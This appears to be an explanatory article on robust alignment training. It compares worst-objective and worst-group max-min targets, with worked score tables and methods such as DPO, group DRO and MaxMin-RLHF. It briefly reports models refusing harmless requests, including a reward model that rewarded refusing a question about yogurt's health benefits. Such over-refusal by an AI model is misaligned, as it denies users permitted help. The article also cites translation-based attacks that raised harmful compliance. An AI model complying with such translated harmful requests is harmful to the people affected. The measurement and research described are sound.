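# Worst-case objective versus worst-off user as targets of robust alignment training

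## What are the two worst cases?

Robust alignment training methods tune a language model to make the lowest of several scores as high as possible, whereas ordinary training raises the average. The scores may belong to different *objectives*, which are dimensions of behaviour that developers grade separately, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity. They may also belong to different *groups*, which are sets of users or prompts whose results developers average and report together. A model's "worst case" is then either the objective it scores lowest on or the group it serves worst. Both meanings lead to nearly the same mathematics, maximising a minimum (max-min), and are easy to confuse.

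The open chat model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct behaves well on average but has both weaknesses: it is less harmless than helpful, and less safe in other languages than in English. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave it 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, first in English and then in reworked versions translated into dozens of languages. A second language model judged the answers. Olmo complied with none of the English originals but with 13.7% of the translated versions. It refused 4.6% of harmless requests built from the same sentence frames.

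Native and fluent speakers who checked the data agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of Olmo's refusals were probably right, and its true helpfulness may be higher than measured. English is not always safer, since Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied with 13.0% of the English originals and 5.3% of the translations. Olmo's pattern, in which English is safer, is more common. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating unsafe prompts into languages with little training text raised the rate of successful attacks on one widely used model from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

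"Worst-case training" for a model like Olmo could mean closing either of two gaps. One developer might improve harmlessness in every language, including English, until it matches helpfulness. Another might improve both helpfulness and safety in the model's weaker languages until their speakers are served as well as English speakers. The two developers would need to collect different data.

Published scores often show only one of the two gaps, either between objectives or between groups of users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% on harmful requests and a refusal rate of 0% on benign ones, for the model without a system prompt. Both figures pool seven languages, so they show the difference between the objectives but hide any difference between speakers of Hindi and speakers of French. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of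 developer documentation, lists results by language, but only for one objective, performance on a general knowledge test. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%.

### Training on preferences

The scores that robust training works with usually come from human comparisons. Developers start from a language model that has already learned to produce reasonable answers, the *reference model*. They have it write two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. After collecting many such comparisons they fit a *reward model*, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives a number to any answer $y$ to any prompt $x$. The usual link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

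$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad \text{where } d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) \text{ is the lead of } y_1 \text{ over } y_2.$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the comparisons therefore can't determine a zero point for the rewards.

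A single reward model also averages over the people who made the comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that fitting one model to pooled data recovers the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose four-fifths of the labels come from people who choose the more cheerful of two answers nine times in ten, and the rest from people who choose it one time in ten. The pooled rate is 74%, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 1.0 for the cheerful answer. That matches neither group, since the majority's own lead would be 2.2 and the minority's would be minus 2.2.

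With a reward model in hand, developers train the *policy*. This is the language model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. They look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ drawn from a collection $D$ and answers $y$ drawn from the policy. The second is the *KL penalty*. The KL divergence is the average, over the same prompts and answers, of $\log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves probability onto answers that were unlikely under the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how large the penalty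 is for a given divergence.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from, so a policy that moves far from them can earn high but unreliable rewards. Without the penalty, a policy may also end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers. The standard way to carry out the maximisation is reinforcement learning, which samples answers, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that scored well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

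Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It uses a formula that expresses the reward in terms of the best policy and the reference model, so developers can fit the policy directly to the human comparisons, with the KL penalty built in.

### The score table and the three targets

Describing the Olmo case takes more than one reward. Developers who care about several objectives can collect comparisons for each and fit a separate reward to each. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for instance, uses a separate Bradley-Terry model for every objective. Developers then usually train on a sum of the rewards with fixed weights. The weights are awkward to choose because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict and, in the words of *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*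 (2025), come "with no natural scalarization", meaning no obvious way to combine them into one number.

A *score table* keeps the numbers apart. It has one row for each group and one column for each objective. Number the groups $g = 1, \dots, m$ and the objectives $k = 1, \dots, K$. The cell in row $g$ and column $k$ holds the average score of policy $\pi$ for that group on that objective:

$$s_{gk}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_g,\ y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r_{gk}(x,y) \right].$$

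$D_g$ is the collection of prompts from group $g$, and $r_{gk}$ is the reward for objective $k$ by that group's standards. If all groups have the same standards, $r_{gk}$ is the same function for every group, and the rows differ only in their prompts.

Averaging over the table's groups and objectives takes two sets of weights. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ among all users or prompts, and let $w_k$ be the importance the developer gives to objective $k$. All weights are nonnegative, and each set sums to 1. Ordinary training maximises the grand average $\sum_g \sum_k p_g w_k s_{gk}(\pi)$.

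The table shows a hypothetical assistant with the same kind of problem as Olmo. Each cell gives the percentage of good answers, and the two objectives have equal weight.

| Group | Share of users | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 80% | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| Swahili speakers | 20% | 86 | 70 | 78 |
| All users | 100% | 92.4 | 86 | 89.2 |

The grand average, 89.2, looks respectable. Three different minima lie behind it, and each gives a target for training.

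The **worst-objective target** averages down each column first and then takes the lowest result:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{k}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} p_g\, s_{gk}(\pi).$$

For the invented assistant the minimum is 86, the harmlessness score over all users.

The **worst-group target** averages along each row first:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_{gk}(\pi).$$

Its minimum is 78, the combined score of the Swahili speakers.

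The **worst-cell target** does no averaging across the table:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g,\,k}\ s_{gk}(\pi).$$

The smallest entry is 70, which is harmlessness for Swahili speakers. An average is never lower than its smallest entry, so this minimum can never be higher than either of the other two figures.

Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on whether the target averages or minimises first. Raising harmlessness for English speakers from 90 to 95 lifts the lowest objective score from 86 to 90 but leaves the Swahili speakers' combined score at 78. Raising helpfulness for Swahili speakers from 86 to 96 lifts their combined score from 78 to 83 but leaves harmlessness over all users at 86. Neither change affects the worst cell. Under the worst-objective target, a large group can by itself lift a weak objective to an acceptable score, because the shares $p_g$ are applied before the minimum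 is taken. The worst-group target doesn't use those shares, so a group with 2% of the users counts as much as one with 80%. The weights $w_k$ affect only the worst-group target.

All three formulas leave out the KL penalty, which actual training includes. Chakraborty and colleagues subtract it once, after taking the minimum over groups. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also gives a version with the penalty inside the minimum, so that each group's score includes the penalty for departing from the reference model on that group's prompts. The formulas also assume that a 70 in one cell is comparable to a 70 in another, but Bradley-Terry rewards do not guarantee this because they have no fixed zero.

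### Where the targets come from

The worst-group target comes from two sources. One is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains classifiers to minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which builds on earlier work by Hu and by Oren and their colleagues, starts with the broader aim of low loss under every possible mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the hardest mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, and the aim reduces to minimising the highest group loss. If loss is the negative of score, this is the same as maximising the lowest group score. *TPO* (2026), a paper on robust preference training, traces the methods of Chakraborty and Ramesh to this formula. The other source is the egalitarian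 rule of social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's interests into one decision. The rule picks the option under which the worst-off person fares best, and Chakraborty and colleagues take it from the economist Amartya Sen as the motive for their method.

The worst-objective target comes from multi-objective optimisation, where engineers trade off criteria such as cost and weight. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) contrasts the weighted sum with the weighted Chebyshev method, in which the designer fixes an ideal value $z_i$ for each criterion $c_i$ and minimises the largest weighted deviation from it, $\max_i w_i |c_i - z_i|$. If the weights are equal and every score has the same ideal value as its ceiling, the lowest score has the largest deviation, so minimising that deviation maximises the lowest score. In *The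 Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to policies because a weighted sum can leave one objective very low even when the weights look sensible. They call the minimum the "egalitarian welfare function" and speak of fairness among goals, although the goals in their opening example are the speed and passenger safety of a single car.

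## When do the two targets pick different models?

Two models can have exactly the same set of scores and still swap ranks when the target changes. Suppose a developer must choose among three finished models for two equal-sized groups of users, A and B. Each model is scored from 0 to 1 for each group on two equally weighted objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. Model P serves A well and B badly on both objectives, as a model might if nearly all its training data came from A. Model Q is very helpful but often unsafe, equally so for both groups. Model R is mediocre on both objectives for both groups.

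| Model | A helpful | A harmless | B helpful | B harmless | Lowest objective | Lowest group | Lowest cell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The worst-objective target picks P, because both of P's objectives average 0.7 over the two groups, while Q's harmlessness averages only 0.5. The worst-group target picks Q, because each group's combined score is 0.7 under Q, while group B's is only 0.5 under P. Each target ranks the other's winner last. The worst-cell target picks R, the only model with no cell below 0.6. Under ordinary training on the average, P and Q tie and R scores lower.

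P and Q contain the same four scores, two 0.9s and two 0.5s. The 0.5s share a row in P and a column in Q. The average and the lowest score don't depend on that arrangement, so P and Q tie on both.

A fourth model, S, scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness with group A, and the reverse with group B. Each objective and each group averages 0.7, so S ties with P under the worst-objective target and with Q under the worst-group target. But S is still unsafe for group A and unhelpful for group B, and its two low scores are as low as any in P or Q.

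Researchers who study bias in classifiers call this pattern fairness gerrymandering. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) explains that a group average lets some members receive poor scores as long as others in the group score high enough to compensate. A classifier can look fair by gender and by skin tone while making most of its errors on darker-skinned women. The same arithmetic applies to the score table, although it crosses people with kinds of behaviour rather than two attributes of people. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out that fairness at every intersection implies fairness on each attribute, but not the reverse. Checking the intersections takes more data because their number grows exponentially with the number of attributes. A developer who divides users by language, age and profession soon has too few examples in each cell to measure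 anything reliably.

### Averages, minima and their order

Because an average is never lower than its smallest entry, the lowest cell can never exceed the lowest objective score or the lowest group score. For any objective $k$,

$$\sum_{g} p_g\, s_{gk} \;\ge\; \min_{g} s_{gk} \;\ge\; \min_{h,\,j} s_{hj}.$$

The second step holds because the smallest entry in one column can't be below the smallest entry in the whole table. The bound holds for every objective, so it holds for the lowest one. The same two steps along a row, with the weights $w_k$ in place of the shares $p_g$, prove the bound for groups. So if a developer gets every cell up to at least 0.6, every objective and every group also scores at least 0.6.

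In the other direction, a high average on every objective guarantees little for the worst-off group. Suppose no score can exceed 1 and every objective averages at least $v$ over all users. A group with share $p$ of the users fares worst when everyone else scores 1, so its average on each objective is at least $(v - (1-p))/p$. For $v = 0.7$ and a group containing half the users, that is 0.4. For a group with 30% of the users or fewer, the formula gives zero or less, so a model can reach 0.7 on every objective while failing 30% of its users completely. The lowest objective score can be higher than the lowest group score, as in P, or lower, as in Q.

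The worst-cell target has only one version because the order in which the two minima are taken doesn't affect the result. Finding the weakest objective within each group and then the worst of those results gives the smallest entry in the table, and so does finding the worst group within each objective and then the worst of those.

A minimum and an average can't change places. In model S, averaging over the groups first gives 0.7 for each objective, and the minimum of those is 0.7. Taking each group's weakest objective first gives 0.5 and 0.5, and their average is 0.5. In general,

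$$\sum_{g} p_g \min_{k} s_{gk} \;\le\; \min_{k} \sum_{g} p_g\, s_{gk},$$

because a group's weakest score is no higher than its score on any particular objective, and that remains true after averaging.

Economists face the same problem when they compare policies with uncertain results. In *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, Ke and Zhang (2026) consider a policy that gives one of two people an income of 1 and the other 0, with each person equally likely to get the 1. If the policymaker judges each outcome by its poorer person and then averages across outcomes, the policy is worth 0. If she first averages each person's income across outcomes and then looks at the poorer person, it is worth one half. Ke and Zhang call the two procedures "both useful yet mutually incompatible". Their example allows any inequality-averse rule, of which the minimum is an extreme case.

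Ordinary training maximises the grand average, which comes out the same in either order. Very few other rules have this property. *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question* (Li, Rohde and Wakker, 2026) discusses a theorem that goes back to the economist André Nataf in 1948, and *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects* (Mongin and Pivato, 2015) proves a general form of it. Suppose a developer wants a ranking of models based on the score table. Replacing one group's row with a row that is better for that group should always improve the model, whatever the other rows contain. Replacing one objective's column with a better column should also always improve it, whatever the other columns contain. If the ranking is also continuous and rises whenever any single cell rises, the theorem implies that it must be a sum of separate terms, one for each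 cell.

The worst-objective and worst-group targets are not sums of that kind, and each lacks one of the two properties. Under the worst-objective target, the best treatment for B depends on what A gets. If A's users have a helpful but unsafe assistant, giving B's users a safe but unhelpful one (model S, 0.7) scores higher than giving them a helpful but unsafe one (model Q, 0.5). If A's users have the safe but unhelpful assistant, the ranking for B reverses, because B's assistant is chosen to balance the totals. Under the worst-group target, the best result on one objective depends on the result on the other. When A gets the more helpful assistant, giving B the safer one scores higher, and vice versa, so a team that works only on harmlessness can't tell which of two results is better without the helpfulness scores.

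The theorem doesn't apply to the worst-cell target, because that target doesn't rise when a cell other than the lowest one improves. Additive rules can still come very close to it. One sums $-e^{-\tau s}$ over all the cells, where a larger $\tau$ gives low scores more weight. This sum ranks P above R at $\tau = 1$, as the plain average does, but ranks R above P at $\tau = 10$.

Research on poverty offers an even closer parallel. Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2011), in *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework*, study tables with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, such as health or education. "Column-first" measures, such as the United Nations' Human Poverty Index, total each attribute over all people and then combine the totals, as the worst-objective target does. One of their examples compares a society in which one person lacks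 both of two goods with a society in which each person lacks one, the same difference as between P and S. They prove that no column-first measure can have three attractive properties together: treating people symmetrically, responding to at least some exchanges of one attribute between two people, and counting overall deprivation as higher whenever it rises in one attribute and falls in none.

P and S differ only in harmlessness, where P gives A 0.9 and B 0.5, and S gives the reverse. A column-first measure that prefers S must rate S's harmlessness column above P's, whatever the helpfulness column contains. Swapping the names A and B in both models makes the two harmlessness columns trade places, so the measure must then prefer P, even though only the names have changed.

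It isn't always obvious that S should rank above P. Pattanaik and colleagues argue that concentrated hardship is clearly worse when one lack aggravates another, as when cold does more harm to people who are already hungry. When the attributes complement each other, they find no clear answer. To tell the two cases apart, they advise collecting data on which things each person lacks. For a language model, that means keeping the whole score table, because P and S have the same average on each objective.

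### When the worst-off user is the weakest objective

Measures that start with attributes and measures that start with people are guaranteed to agree only under "extremely stringent conditions", according to Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu (2003) in *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework*. Work on language models often assumes one such set of conditions.

Suppose all groups send the same prompts and judge each objective by the same standards. Every row of the score table is then identical, and a single score $s_k(\pi)$ for each objective $k$ is enough. If the groups also gave the objectives the same weights, they would all have the same combined score and nobody would be worst off. So let them differ in how much they care about each objective. Group $g$ has its own weights $w_{gk}$, which are nonnegative and sum to 1, and its combined score is

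$$u_g(\pi) = \sum_{k} w_{gk}\, s_k(\pi) \;\ge\; \min_{k} s_k(\pi).$$

Whatever its weights, then, no group can be served worse than the weakest objective.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, state this assumption explicitly. The reward for each objective is its "inherent value", which is the same for every group, and the weights are each group's "subjective part". They also allow groups that dislike uneven results, which combine the scores by a power mean, $\left(\sum_k w_{gk}\, s_k^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}$ with $q \le 1$. This is the ordinary weighted average at $q = 1$ and approaches the minimum as $q$ goes to minus infinity. For positive scores, a power mean, like a weighted average, is never below the smallest score, so these groups have the same protection.

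If every weighting is possible, the bound becomes exact. Take a model that scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness. A user who gives helpfulness a weight of $w$ and harmlessness the rest gets

$$0.8w + 0.5(1-w) = 0.5 + 0.3w.$$

With equal weights that is 0.65. With a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness it is 0.56, and a user who cares only about harmlessness gets 0.5. Nobody gets less, so the worst-off conceivable user is the person who cares about nothing except the weakest objective. The same is true of any model and any number of objectives:

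$$\min_{w} \sum_{k} w_k\, s_k(\pi) = \min_{k} s_k(\pi).$$

Each model therefore has the same value under both targets, so both must pick the same model. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because groups that send identical prompts have identical penalties.

Under the *unknown-weights argument*, a developer who doesn't know how users weigh the objectives, and wants to protect every user, should maximise the weakest objective. *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, a workshop paper, uses this argument to justify maximising the worst reward. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for treating the weights as unknown. Later users may differ from the test sample on which developers tuned the weights. Demographic information doesn't reliably predict what an individual wants.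 Finally, developers can learn a user's weights from earlier conversations only if they have such conversations.

Son and colleagues apply the idea while a model is writing, choosing each stretch of text to protect the objective that is doing worst. Their problem is a game between a policy that tries to raise the weighted score and an opponent who picks the weights. The score is linear in the weights, and with the KL penalty it is concave in the policy, so the minimax theorem lets them exchange the two steps:

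$$\max_{\pi}\min_{w}\Big[\sum_{k} w_k s_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big] = \min_{w}\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k} w_k s_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

On the right, the opponent moves first and looks for the *least favourable weights*, those under which even the best policy scores lowest. These weights often cover several objectives. Suppose there is no penalty and every gain in helpfulness brings an equal loss in harmlessness, so that the two scores always sum to 1. A user who cares about only one objective could get a score of 1 from the right model, but a user with equal weights gets 0.5 from any model. Equal weights are therefore the least favourable, and 0.5 is also the highest value that the lower score can reach. Once a particular model is fixed, say with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the worst-off user is again the one who cares only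 about the weaker objective.

### Where the agreement breaks down

If groups send different prompts, the rows of the table differ and the bound can fail. For example, P scores 0.7 on its weakest objective, but its worst-off group gets 0.5. If the developer also doesn't know how users weight the objectives, the worst-off conceivable user in each group cares only about that group's weakest objective. To protect all such users, the developer has to raise the lowest cell in the table. In the opening example that means choosing R, which neither the worst-objective nor the worst-group target would pick.

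Common standards are just as necessary, but users may not share them even for an objective that sounds uncontroversial, such as harmlessness. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compared the harmlessness reward model used in training with a held-out one. The first rewarded the policy for refusing to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", and the second penalised the refusal. If two groups of users disagreed that much about what counts as harmless, one harmlessness score could not represent both groups.

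The bound fails when some users want the opposite of what an objective rewards. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.9 on brevity, but some users want long answers and would score the same length at $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. If they weight helpfulness and length equally, they get 0.45, far below the weakest official objective. Making the answers even shorter would raise the brevity score and make these users worse off, so no nonnegative weight on brevity can represent their preference. The same problem arises in the earlier example from Chakraborty and colleagues' setting, where one group liked cheerful answers and the other disliked them. The developer can restore the bound by adding detail as a separate objective, on which this model scores 0.1. But every gain on detail is then an equal loss on brevity, so the lower of the two scores can never rise above 0.5.

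The comparison also needs a common scale, which Bradley-Terry rewards don't provide.

A less obvious assumption is that the model doesn't know the user's weights. Lee and colleagues drop it by putting the weights at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and training a single model to follow them. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model gave a list if all the weight was on helpfulness, added a reminder to check local laws and licences if the weights were equal, and refused if all the weight was on harmlessness. Users at either extreme therefore get answers suited to them. Lee and colleagues found that the weighted score was far higher at the two extremes than near the middle, where the model has to reconcile conflicting demands. The conflict in their data was severe, with the two reward models putting only about 26% of answer pairs in the same order,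 compared with half for unrelated scores.

The worst-off user of such a model is therefore someone with mixed priorities rather than a single objective. The lowest score may be no higher than before. If the model served every weighting as well as a separate model trained for it, the user with the least favourable weights would be worst off and, by the minimax exchange, would get exactly what the best worst-objective policy could guarantee to everyone. Where helpfulness and harmlessness trade off one for one, users with equal weights still get 0.5. All other users gain from a model that is given their weights, and those who care about a single objective go from 0.5 to 1.

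Developers often already know something about the weights. Suppose every user gives helpfulness a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. One available model scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness, and another scores 0.6 on both. Under the worst-objective target, the second model is better because its lowest score is 0.6, against 0.5 for the first. But the first gives every user a weighted score between 0.62 and 0.68, so all of them would be better off with it. The second model would be the right choice only if some users gave helpfulness a weight below one third, and in this example none do.

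How much caution is appropriate depends on how lopsided the weights can be. If there are $K$ objectives and every user gives each of them a weight of at least $\delta$, the lowest possible combined score is

$$K\delta \times (\text{average objective score}) + (1 - K\delta) \times (\text{lowest objective score}).$$

With $\delta = 0$ this is the worst-objective target, and with $\delta = 1/K$ it is the plain average. In the example $\delta$ is 0.4, so the average gets 80% of the weight and the minimum gets 20%.

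Specialists in decision-making under uncertain preferences routinely narrow the weights in this way. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), which deals with healthcare management, describes robust optimisation as protection against the worst case over a set of plausible weights. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) warns that worst-case decisions may be too conservative when the set of possible preferences is large, so it shrinks the set. For language models, *MATO* (2026) shifts weight towards neglected objectives while the model writes, but keeps the weights close to those the user asked for. Xiong and Singh ask people to name the objective on which two answers differ most, and estimate a group's weights from how often its members name each objective.

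Narrowing the set of plausible weights is safe when it removes only weightings that nobody has. Removing weightings that few people have leaves those users unprotected. Lee and colleagues prove a small result that shows this danger. Suppose 10% of users have unusual priorities. One model gives the majority 0.9 and these users 0.5, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The average over users favours the first model, 0.86 to 0.78. A worst-case target would also favour the first if its set of plausible weights were drawn around the majority, but it would favour the second if the set included the unusual 10%.

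## How is a model trained for its worst-off group?

Maximising the lowest group score is harder than maximising an average because the worst-off group can change during training. A step that helps Swahili speakers may leave another group at the bottom, which the next step then has to help. Training methods for the worst-group target therefore repeatedly measure each group's score and give more weight to whichever group is behind. The basic technique comes from group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks in 2019.

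### Group DRO

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$ of a network with parameters $\theta$. Group DRO looks for the parameters that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_{\theta}\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{g} \alpha_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because the hardest mixture of groups is the worst group alone.

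The right-hand side describes a game in which one player picks the parameters to make the weighted loss small and the other picks the weights to make it large. Sagawa and colleagues have the players alternate small moves. The second player raises the weight of any group with a high loss, and then the first takes a gradient step on the reweighted loss. A group whose loss is slightly higher than the others' gains a little weight, and its weight keeps growing while its loss stays higher.

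On its own, training for the worst-off group did little for large networks. In one test, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where waterbirds usually appeared over water. A network that relies on the background can do well on average but fail on the small group of waterbirds shown on land. A large network can also memorise its training pictures, so its training loss falls almost to zero in every group. No group then stands out as the worst, and the failures appear only on new pictures.

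Sagawa and colleagues solved this with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. They penalised large parameters much more heavily than usual, or stopped training early. Group DRO then raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points over ordinary training on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

### Group robust preference optimization

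Ramesh and colleagues apply the same game to DPO. Take a comparison in which a member of group $g$ preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ on prompt $x$. The quantity

$$h_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

measures how far training has moved probability towards the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the DPO loss on that comparison is $-\log \sigma(\beta h_\pi)$. Averaging it over all the comparisons from group $g$ gives the group's loss $L_g(\pi)$, and group robust preference optimization solves

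$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{g} \alpha_g L_g(\pi).$$

A loss of 0.9 means that the policy, read as a Bradley-Terry model, typically gives the group's actual choices a probability of 41%, and a loss of 0.5 means 61%. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so $h_\pi$ is zero and every group has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, no matter how well the model serves it. The loss measures agreement with a group's recorded choices, not the reward the group gets from the model's own answers.

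After each step, the weights change by the rule

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{j} \alpha_j\, e^{\eta L_j}},$$

where the step size $\eta$ sets how fast they move. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.9 and 0.5, and $\eta = 1$. Multiplying gives $0.5\,e^{0.9} \approx 1.23$ and $0.5\,e^{0.5} \approx 0.82$. Dividing by the total gives new weights of about 0.60 and 0.40. If the losses never changed, the first group's weight would reach 0.69 after a second update and 0.98 after ten. Normally the extra weight brings that group's loss down, and the weights stop moving once the losses are equal.

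The full algorithm uses one comparison at a time. It picks a group in proportion to the group's share of the data, then divides the loss by that share. A group with a tenth of the data is picked a tenth of the time, but its loss is multiplied by ten, so its size alone doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss when only the model's last layer is trained. The error after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it may take four times as many steps. The guarantee applies to the average of the parameters over the whole run, not the final parameters, and it doesn't extend to training all the layers of a language model.

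Their first experiments used two artificial groups and 300 comparisons, and separated the effect of a group's size from that of its preferences. When the groups differed only in size, the simpler method of weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size came closer to the robust method. When the groups were the same size but had different preferences, this weighting changed nothing, while the robust method still lowered the worst group's loss. The robust method's advantage over balancing the data therefore comes from groups that are harder to learn.

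The main test used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country had between 309 and 712 multiple-choice questions, and each prompt included the country's label. Ramesh and colleagues treated a country's most popular option as the preferred answer and another option, chosen at random, as the rejected one.

For this test they replaced the DPO loss with the identity preference optimisation (IPO) loss, the squared distance between $h_\pi$ and a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$. The DPO loss keeps falling as $h_\pi$ grows, so the policy can become nearly certain to produce the preferred answer, with the KL penalty having almost no effect. The IPO loss rises again if $h_\pi$ exceeds the target. This addresses a risk similar to the memorisation that undermined group DRO.

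Over five training runs, the robust version had a lower loss on the worst country than ordinary IPO, put more of that country's answer pairs in the right order, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries. The algorithm raised the weights of two countries that were behind before preference training began. The test shows that the method works on multiple-choice questions, but the test simplifies each country's views, because an option chosen by 40% of a country's respondents counts as its preference just as much as one chosen by 90%.

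Ramesh and colleagues report that their method has little advantage over ordinary training when the groups have equal amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. The groups' losses then stay close together, so the group weights barely change and the method becomes almost the same as ordinary DPO. The researchers acknowledge that concentrating on the worst group can lower average performance. They offer a version that combines the worst-group and average objectives, but leave open how to balance the two.

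### MaxMin-RLHF

Group robust preference optimization requires comparisons labeled by the group they came from. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, can identify the groups itself. It also fits a reward model for each group, whereas DPO has no separate reward model.

The case for several reward models starts with the error a single one makes for each group. In the earlier example of cheerful answers, the pooled rate of 74% is 16 points from the majority's 90% and 64 points from the minority's 10%. With two groups, each group's error is the difference between the two groups' rates (here 80 points) multiplied by the other group's share.

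Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those of the model that fits group $g$:

$$\|\phi_{\mathrm{pooled}} - \phi_g\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon_g\,(1-p_g)}{4D}.$$

Here $p_g$ is the group's share of the data, and $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the features that the reward model uses to describe an answer. The number $\epsilon_g$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, it is the difference between their choice probabilities, which is 0.8 in the example.

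Their "impossibility result" extends the bound from rewards to policies. A group with distinctive preferences always gets less penalised reward from the policy trained on the pooled reward than it would from a policy made only for that group. The lower bound on this shortfall rises as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

Max-min training can't remove the shortfall either. If two groups have different ideal policies, any policy that treats them alike falls short for at least one. The theorem shows that pooled training puts most of the shortfall on small, unusual groups. Whether it should fall elsewhere is a separate question, which Chakraborty and colleagues answer with the egalitarian rule.

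Training has two stages. The first uses expectation-maximisation to sort users into groups and fit a reward model to each. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Each user joins the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that user's choices together. For example, if one model gives a user's three choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, their product is 0.336. If another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the product is 0.06, so the user joins the first model's group. The algorithm then refits each reward model to its group's comparisons and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

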